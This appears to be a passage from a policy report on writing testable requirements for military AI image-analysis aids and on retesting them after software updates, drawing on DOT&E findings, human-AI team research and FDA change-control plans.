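The 2024 test manual still tells programs on the pathway for major systems to include their requirements from JCIDS, the old system. Programs on the software pathway, the most likely one for an image aid, can use a shorter *capability needs statement*. They also have a *user agreement*, in which the service commits to keeping users involved. A program office could use this agreement to secure analysts' time for the trial.

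The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, promises in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to overhaul test policy. It also wants testers to help programs write "testable, operationally relevant requirements" early in development, but staff cuts have left it with fewer people to do so.

### Requirements that come close

No published requirement for a military AI aid appears to combine a joint threshold with a baseline, an operator population and a confidence level. The closest is the Navy's requirement for its submarine sonar, whose software processes sound and displays it to an operator. According to DOT&E's report on the sonar for 2017, the key performance parameter for hunting submarines was the difference between the system's detection time and the operator's. *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests* (Khoury, Clutter and Lillard, 2015) defines the Navy's measure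 as the median time an operator takes to detect a submarine once its signal is available for display.

Software alone cannot meet such a requirement, because a person has to notice the signal. But the measure can get worse when detection improves. Suppose new software makes a signal available four minutes earlier, and the operator notices it one minute earlier. The crew has found the submarine sooner, but the delay between the signal appearing and the operator noticing it has grown by three minutes. DOT&E recommended that the Navy consider a more mission-oriented measure, though it did not give this reason.

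The Army used a simpler comparison for ATLAS, an automated targeting system for ground combat vehicles. In a notice to industry quoted by Inside Defense, it asked for a system to find, identify and fire on targets "at least [three times] faster than the current manual process". This gives a measure, a baseline and a minimum gain, but it doesn't cover accuracy, so a crew could meet it while firing at the wrong vehicles.

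For IVAS, an augmented-reality headset for infantry, the Army surveyed soldiers during tests but set no minimum level of user acceptance. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that Army policy did not require one, and warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset soldiers might not want to use. It recommended defining acceptance levels before a test called Soldier Touch Point 5, which the Army had already held in March, a month before the audit came out.

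In Army Times' *DOD audit says Army's $22 billion mixed reality goggle needed more soldier* (2022), an Army spokesman replied that soldier acceptance was "a factor, but not the only factor". That is fair, because people can like equipment that makes them worse at their jobs. But IVAS also performed poorly. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an infantry company accomplished its missions more successfully with its existing equipment than with IVAS. On one firing range, soldiers with the headset hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly. The mission comparison is weak evidence, because the company carried out only two missions with the headset and one without it.

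DOT&E (2015) reported that the P-8A patrol aircraft could meet all its main performance requirements and still have significant shortfalls in its mission, because the requirements described supporting characteristics of the aircraft rather than what crews had to achieve with it.

### Rewriting "90% accuracy"

A typical weak requirement is "The system shall achieve 90% accuracy." It leaves the test undefined, so one tester could run the model on archived pictures, half of them showing launchers, while another could watch analysts use the model for a day.

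Each row of the table replaces one part of the sentence. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the new requirement. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | What the weak sentence leaves open | Wording for the launcher aid |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding launchers or naming them | Report each mobile launcher in a satellite image, with its position, within ten minutes of the image's arrival |
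| Unit of acceptance | The model or a person using it | One analyst using the model and display offered for fielding, on the unit's normal workstation |
| Operators and training | Engineers or ordinary analysts | Analysts drawn by lot from everyone qualified in three named units, after the two-day course that all users will take |
| Conditions | Clear desert or netting in snow | 60 images an hour for seven and a half hours, with normal radio traffic; a launcher in one image in ten; equal shares of desert, forest and snow; a third of launchers under netting |
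| Measure | Which errors count | Share of launchers reported within 100 meters of their true position, and share of launcher-free images wrongly reported |
| Baseline | 90 percent compared with what | The same analysts using their present tools on different images of the same kinds, with the order of sessions and the image sets assigned at random |
| Margin | How much better is enough | Launchers found: more than the baseline (minimum), or more by over three percentage points (desired). False reports: up by less than half a point |
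| Confidence level | Whether a lucky day counts | The whole 95 percent confidence interval must meet each margin, allowing for differences between analysts and between images; 80 percent power to detect a five-point gain in launchers found |
| Consequence of failure | What happens next | If the aid misses the minimum or the limit on false reports, units keep their present tools, and the supplier may enter one larger trial with new images |

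Two testers who followed this wording would run the same trial with different analysts and images. Under the earlier assumptions about how much analysts vary, the trial would need about 29 analysts. Each would work one shift with the aid and one without it, judging 450 images per shift, 45 of which would show a launcher.

Military requirements usually give the minimum as a *threshold* and the desired level as an *objective*. In a trial of this size, an aid would need a measured gain of about 3.5 points to meet the minimum and 6.5 to reach the desired level. An aid with a true gain of five points would meet the minimum about 80 percent of the time and reach the desired level about 20 percent of the time. Reaching the desired level should therefore earn the supplier a bonus or a larger order, and a program office should not treat missing it as a failure.

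Officials should convert the margin for false reports into a number of reports. On an ordinary day with 100 launchers in 10,000 images, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to about 50 more false reports, while a five-point gain in detection finds five more launchers. A commander might reject that trade. Halving the margin would take about four times as many launcher-free images, but those are plentiful.

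The wording leaves out a limit on how far the team may score below the AI alone. Adding the four-point limit discussed earlier would require a trial with roughly 20 times as many independent decisions if the true shortfall is three points. Testers can still run the model on the trial's images and report its score.

The capability document should contain the parts that users care about and that will last for years, such as the task, the conditions and the margins. The model's version number and the exact number of analysts belong in the test plan, which testers can revise more easily.

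### When a failure changes nothing

A performance threshold may have little effect if the requirement doesn't state what happens when a system misses it. Requirement writers may be tempted to leave this out because it binds their own superiors. In a test that ended in September 2006, a version of the Navy's submarine sonar missed its thresholds against diesel submarines and for detecting and avoiding mines. According to DOT&E's report on the test, the Navy was also continuing to install new versions before testing them operationally.

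The Navy continued to install new versions before operators had tested them. It began installing two later versions in August 2019 and November 2020, but operators did not start laboratory tests of them until January 2022, according to DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)*. Connection problems between two sites then delayed the tests, and DOT&E had too little data for even a preliminary assessment.

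The Navy updates the software every two years, and holding back a better version would also have a downside. A requirement can allow for this by naming an official who may field the aid before it has passed the test, for a fixed period and with written reasons. IVAS shows why the period should be fixed. After the poor results, the Army planned improved versions but still intended to field 5,000 headsets of the tested version, with better reliability.

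### What the supplier owes

The supplier controls the software, but the government chooses, trains and assigns the analysts. If payment depended entirely on the joint result, a supplier could lose money because a unit had cut its training course. It would raise its price to cover that risk, or ask to pick and train the analysts itself, which would spoil the trial. Paying only for the algorithm's accuracy would give the supplier little reason to care whether anyone could use the software.

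The contract should therefore make the supplier responsible for what it controls:

| Supplier's obligation | Example for the launcher aid |
|---|---|
| Standalone performance | Finds at least 74 percent of launchers, with false alarms on no more than 5 percent of launcher-free images, on pictures the supplier has not seen |
| Interface | Shows every flag within two seconds and lets an analyst reject it in one step |
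| Logs | Records each flag, when it appeared, what the analyst did and when, in a format the government can read |
| Trial support | Freezes the software during the trial and repairs breakdowns without coaching analysts |

The 74 percent is the low gate calculated earlier. In the acceptance test, the government picks the analysts, teaches the course, runs the trial and decides whether the system passes.

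The Department of Defense manual already requires contracts to give testers access to the supplier's test plans, data, facilities and simulation tools, and to records of the data used to train AI. Requests for proposals must include an early test strategy, so bidders can learn about the joint trial before they name a price. The manual's list does not specifically mention logs of what operators did, but it is open-ended, so a program office can add them. It should do so because, without these logs, testers cannot work out whether analysts rejected good flags or accepted bad ones.

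If the supplier meets all its obligations and the analysts still do no better than before, the government should pay for the software it ordered but not exercise its option to equip more units. This gives the supplier a strong reason to help analysts succeed without making it liable for their mistakes. The logs can then help determine who was at fault. For example, the supplier would need to fix the software if analysts missed launchers because flags loaded slowly, while the government would need to fix the training if they dismissed correct flags in forests that the course never covered.

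### How each side could game the trial

A supplier wants the aid to pass, and so does a program manager whose career depends on it. Other officials may want it to fail, perhaps because they prefer an existing tool or want a lower price. Both sides can use much the same tricks to get the result they want.

Weak baseline crews make an aid look better than it is. A laboratory comparison of two versions of sonar software gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Khoury and colleagues rated operators' experience from 1 to 20, and each extra point shortened the median detection time by about 7 percent. At that rate, a group five points more experienced would detect submarines about 31 percent sooner with the same software. The real improvement from the new version was 46 percent, so a biased choice of operators could have produced much of the same apparent gain. An official who wanted the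 new version to fail could also have made it look worse by assigning it to the novices.

The testers kept the groups balanced by choosing operators at random and recording their proficiency. It is even safer to have the same analysts work both with and without the aid. Testers should also list the tools the baseline crew will have, because taking away a unit's usual databases weakens the baseline just as choosing poor analysts does.

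A trial can mislead if the test analysts get more or less training than ordinary users will. A supplier might offer two weeks of free coaching before the trial, when ordinary users will get two days. An official hostile to the system might cut the course to an afternoon. To guard against both, government instructors should teach the fielding course, and all the time each analyst spends with the aid should be recorded. An independent test agency should choose the analysts by lot, so that neither the supplier nor the program office can replace an unpromising one.

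Easy cases are harder to spot because the requirement itself may allow them. DOT&E's report on the P-8A also criticized requirements that cover only narrow conditions when the services will certainly use the system in others. In the earlier example of two aids tested under increasing amounts of netting, both teams found 80 percent of launchers on average. If the test had left out the heaviest netting, the team with aid X would have found 92 percent and the team with aid Y 82 percent. A supplier of aid X would therefore want the requirement limited to lightly covered launchers, while a competitor would want it to include as much netting as possible.

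Officials can prevent this by specifying in the requirement what share of the images should be of each kind, based on what units expect to face. The test agency should draw images at random within each kind and withhold them from the supplier. In the sonar comparison, operators with both software versions heard the same recordings, including blank ones that revealed false alarms. But DOT&E could not say what faster detection in a later trial that also used recordings was worth at sea, because neither submarine in a recording could maneuver in response.

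If officials can change the measure after seeing the results, an aid that makes no difference is more likely to pass. Such an aid has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly better on any single measure, but a 22 percent chance of looking significantly better on at least one of ten independent measures.

The change can be as small as a scoring rule. In some runs, the sonar operator did not find the submarine before the recording ended. Khoury and colleagues scored the detection time in these runs as at least as long as the submarine's signal had been on the display. If they had dropped those runs, software that made operators miss every difficult submarine could have appeared to speed up detection.

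The test agency should approve the measures, the scoring rules and the method of analysis before the trial, and keep a dated copy. Testers sometimes find a better measure during the trial. They can report its result next to the original one and write the new measure into the requirement for the next trial, but they should judge the current trial by the original measure.

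## Retesting after software updates

A pass covers only the software version that the analysts used in the trial. The trial proposed for the launcher aid needs about 29 analysts and could easily take three months from the first planning meeting to the final report. If the supplier releases a new model every month, the report will describe a model three versions old. Repeating the trial for every release would not work either, because two shifts of testing and a two-day course each time would take up about a fifth of the analysts' working days.

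### The pressure to update

In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Secretary told CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a main criterion for buying models. The order requires only that deployment within 30 days be possible, so an official could still hold a model back. But the Secretary also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

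The Secretary argues that the United States is in a race, that models improve quickly, and that troops should not have to use models that are months or years old. The argument has some merit, because delaying an update also delays any real improvement it brings. It is weaker on how the department will know whether a model has helped. Under the strategy, future funding depends mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its effect on the mission, but usage would be very high even if analysts accepted every flag without looking.

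President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and gives them 120 days to revise their procurement so they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. It also requires testing, and agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Retesting depends on this last requirement, because agencies can't retest a system after an update they don't know about.

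Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum mandates deployment within a month but names no office to ensure that the models are reliable and provides no money for the work. They are only partly right. The one-month deadline comes from the January strategy and is not in the memorandum's public text, although a classified annex was due to follow. The memorandum also orders the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, but it provides no funds for this. Kane and Chaudhry's broader worry, that testers cannot keep up, is harder to answer. In May 2026 the department raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff. If each vendor released a major model every four months, testers would face a new one about every two weeks.

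The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, treats testing as continuous instead of as a final step. Military organizations must check each AI capability against performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring those benchmarks in operation. Operational testers are to accept automated test results and data from live use as evidence, if these are realistic enough. Programs must also involve representative users regularly and record how satisfied they are and how much they use the software. The instruction does not require anyone to measure whether users accept the AI's wrong answers or reject its right ones, so a program could comply and still miss a decline in joint performance.

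### How a better model can make a worse team

Suppose analysts have used the launcher aid for a year. They know it misses launchers in snow, so they search snowy images carefully. They know its flags near quarries are usually wrong, so they dismiss them. Then the supplier installs a new version that works well in snow and near quarries but misses launchers among trees. The analysts keep searching snowy images carefully and dismissing flags near quarries, although those flags are now usually correct, and they don't search wooded areas carefully enough.

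The table applies the team accuracy formula to this case. The last column gives the result if the analysts had worked as well with the new version as with the old one.

| | Old version | New version | New version, same *u* and *c* as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers the AI finds alone | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Share of correct flags dismissed (*u*) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Share of the AI's misses spotted (*c*) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
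| Launchers the team finds | 85% | 84.5% | 88% |

The AI has improved by four points, but the team's performance has fallen by half a point. The unit might reasonably have expected the team to gain three points, so its outdated habits have left the team 3.5 points below that expectation.

The AI's average score doesn't show how much the analysts have to relearn. If an update raises the score from 88 to 92 launchers out of 100, the new version might find all 88 that the old one found plus four more, which changes four answers. Or it might find all 12 that the old one missed and lose eight that the old one found, which changes 20.

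### Experiments on updates

The *compatibility score* is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the launcher example, it is 100 percent if the new version gets all 88 of those answers right, and 91 percent if it gets eight of them wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced the measure in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) and tested whether it matters to people.

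In one experiment, researchers paid online workers to label objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn which kinds the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. If they accepted the advice, they gained 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead choose a method that was always right but earned nothing. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85 percent. Teams did better with the new version if it made no new kinds of error. If it did, they did worse than teams that kept the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust the AI.

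The workers learned after every object whether they had been right, and their results eventually stabilized. Image analysts seldom get such feedback, so they could take much longer to adjust. But trained analysts can search an image themselves and might notice a new kind of error, which the workers had no way to do.

Bansal and colleagues also trained pairs of prediction programs, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The later programs were better overall but got wrong between 24 and 60 percent of the cases that the earlier ones had got right. Few real updates involve such a large jump in data. The researchers could reduce the new errors by changing what the program minimizes in training from its ordinary error penalty *L* to

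L + λD

where *D* penalizes errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much they count. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. A program office could ask the launcher aid's supplier to do the same, but it has much less influence over how a commercial laboratory trains a general model.

Updated language models also get some questions wrong that earlier versions answered correctly. In an example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), a model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, which was correct according to the test's answer key, but its successor chose the howler monkey. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more of these losses when the overall improvement between versions was small, so officials cannot assume that a minor update is harmless.

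Software that could predict which answers an update has made wrong would help testers. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, such as the new model's confidence, on five updates of small open models, and none worked best on all five. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of three cases, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. Their signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which vendors of closed models do not provide. For those models, testers mostly have to compare answers on cases where they already know the correct answer.

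People often miss a harmful update unless they see the right examples. In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat's *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), online participants corrected a software agent that collected colored balls on a grid. Most of them then watched its old and updated versions side by side and chose one. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. When it had, participants who watched both versions on the grid where they had given their corrections chose correctly 42 percent of the time, worse than chance. The figure was 73 percent for those who watched a grid where the two versions' scores differed most. A supplier who demonstrates a new version on the customer's favorite test images may therefore mislead the customer without meaning to.

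### Sorting changes by their effect on operators

A full trial after every security patch would waste the analysts' time. A program office can sort changes into tiers by how much they are likely to alter what operators see and do.

| Change | Example for the launcher aid | Least testing before general release |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers, same display | Security patch | Rerun recorded images to confirm that no answer has changed |
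| Same answers, new display | Flags sorted by confidence | Short session with a few analysts |
| New answers, same task | Retrained model | Rerun, small trial on changed images, release in stages |
| New task, new role for the analyst or another vendor's model | The aid discards images before anyone sees them | Full joint trial |

The Department of War's instruction already applies a simple version of this idea by requiring a person to approve any AI-written code change to a function critical to security or safety.

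A tiered system fails when the person sorting a change misjudges its effect. Even a change that looks harmless, such as a faster server, can affect how analysts work. If flags used to appear a few seconds after the image and now appear with it, analysts may stop looking for themselves first. Program managers will also be tempted to classify large changes as small ones, so the test agency should approve the tier. Because small changes can add up, testers should compare each version with the one that passed the last full trial, not only with the previous version. They should also repeat the full trial after a set period, even if no single change required it.

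### Testing only what changed

For an image aid, the easiest useful step is to run the old and new versions on the same archive and list every image on which they disagree. This takes hours and requires no analysts. The list might show that most of the launchers only the new version misses are among trees.

Testers can then run a small trial on only the images where the versions disagree. Suppose these make up a fifth of the launcher images, and the team's result changes only on them. A five-point loss overall is then a 25-point loss on those images. To detect a fall from 70 to 45 percent with 80 percent power, testers need fewer than 60 independent decisions per version, compared with about 900 for a five-point difference across all images.

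The saving depends on analysts behaving as before on the other four-fifths of images, where the software's answer has not changed. But an analyst who has seen the new version make two strange mistakes may start dismissing its flags on those images too. Testers should therefore include many of them in the retest. The archive also has no images of camouflage that is not yet in use.

Language-model assistants are harder to retest in this way, because people phrase their requests to suit the model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), people using the more capable of two image generators wrote their prompts differently and more often reused or refined earlier ones. Replaying old requests to a new model therefore tests it on wording that its users may soon abandon. Conversations are even harder to replay, because an officer's second question depends on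 the answer to the first.

A small trial also has to use analysts who are used to the old version. Newcomers who learned only the new one have no outdated habits, so testing them would miss the problem. This is a good reason to keep a standing panel of perhaps 12 analysts from several units who use the aid in their normal work and can spend half a day on each update. Testing them on the day of the change and again a month later would show both the disruption and how quickly it fades.

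If the effect of an update varies between analysts with a standard deviation of five points, a panel of 12 cannot reliably detect an average loss of less than about 4.5 points, however many images it judges. Its members will also become unusually good at coping with updates. Replacing a few of them each time and choosing them at random both help.

The list of changed images can also help train analysts. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, considers giving users "update cards" that describe how a new version differs from the old one in performance and limits. He doubts that such general information would help with a particular decision, and warns that frequent updates could overload people with it. A dozen pictures of launchers among trees that the new version misses would probably be more useful to an analyst than a page of revised percentages.

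### Releasing in stages and watching for trouble

After these tests, a program office can still give the new version to a few units first. If it picks the units at random, testers can compare them with the others. Volunteers would be a poor choice because they are likely to be the keenest users. Two weeks in three units will not reveal a grave error that occurs once in 100,000 images. Staged release also puts two versions in service at once, and Hatherley points out that users who move between sites may then get different answers from what looks like the same system.

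Monitoring in service needs to track more than how often analysts reject flags, because that rate can stay almost the same while analysts reject a larger share of correct flags. On the ordinary day described earlier, with 100 launchers in 10,000 images, the aid raises 495 false flags. Suppose analysts reject 95 percent of false flags with both versions, but their rejection rate for correct flags rises from 6 percent with the old version to 9 percent with the new one. The overall rejection rate is 81.6 percent before the update and 81.5 percent after it.

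Surveys may not reveal whether an update has changed how much people rely on the AI. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) found that when an update changed the AI's explanations, people's trust and satisfaction could change while their tendency to follow its advice did not.

Testers need a steady supply of cases with known answers, placed among the real ones. Detecting a rise in *u* from 0.06 to 0.09 with 80 percent power takes about 1,200 correct flags per version, if decisions are independent. Forty analysts each judging three such images per shift would reach that number in ten working days. Detecting the fall in *c* from 0.19 to 0.10 takes about 240 launchers that the AI missed. Detecting the half-point fall in the team's hit rate directly would take about 80,000 decisions per version. The system must remove the planted images before any report leaves the unit, since a commander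 might otherwise act on a launcher that isn't there.

Officials should decide before releasing an update what result would make them return to the old version. Otherwise they may explain away bad results or overreact to one bad week. Weekly checks also need a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5 percent, as in a sequential trial. At 5 percent, a harmless update would have a 64 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm in 20 independent weekly checks.

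The Department of War's instruction lists rollback among the features that software should have, so reverting should be technically possible. But the old version may lack a security fix, or the vendor may have stopped running it, unless the contract requires it to keep the old version available. Reverting is also an update, so analysts who have just learned to search among trees will have to return to searching in snow.

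### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that could combine these steps. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again, provided it follows the plan.

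Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing its AI software should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test each one, including what results count as a pass, and assess the benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain its mammography software on images from a new scanner, but not to adapt it for a different disease.

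A plan for the launcher aid might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the launcher aid |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new images of the same types of launcher |
| Tests of the AI | Finds at least 88 percent of launchers on withheld images, including 97 percent of those the previous version found; no rise in false alarms |
| Tests with operators | The standing panel judges changed and unchanged images; its hit rate falls by no more than an agreed margin |
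| Release | Three randomly chosen units for two weeks, then everyone |
| Known risk | Analysts keep habits suited to the old version; the unit shows them examples of what changed |
| Reversal | Return to the previous version if *u* or *c* on planted images passes a stated limit |

The row on operators goes further than the medical procedure requires. A manufacturer's plan may rely on tests of the software alone, without a new reader study for each change, and those tests would miss the kind of loss that the launcher team suffered. A plan also covers only the changes its drafters foresaw and the tests they thought would catch the harm. Reviewing a plan takes experts, and the Pentagon's test office is short of them, although one review could replace a dozen separate decisions.

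A sequence like this could fit within 30 days. The rerun takes a day or two, the panel could meet in the first week, and the three units could use the new version for the next two weeks. The full trial would still be needed when the department replaces one vendor's language model with another's, as it reportedly did with Anthropic's AI, because a plan limited to retraining would not cover the switch. An official who insists on the 30-day target in such cases will be fielding the new model based on its standalone results, and should limit it to tasks where users can easily check its answers until the trial is complete.
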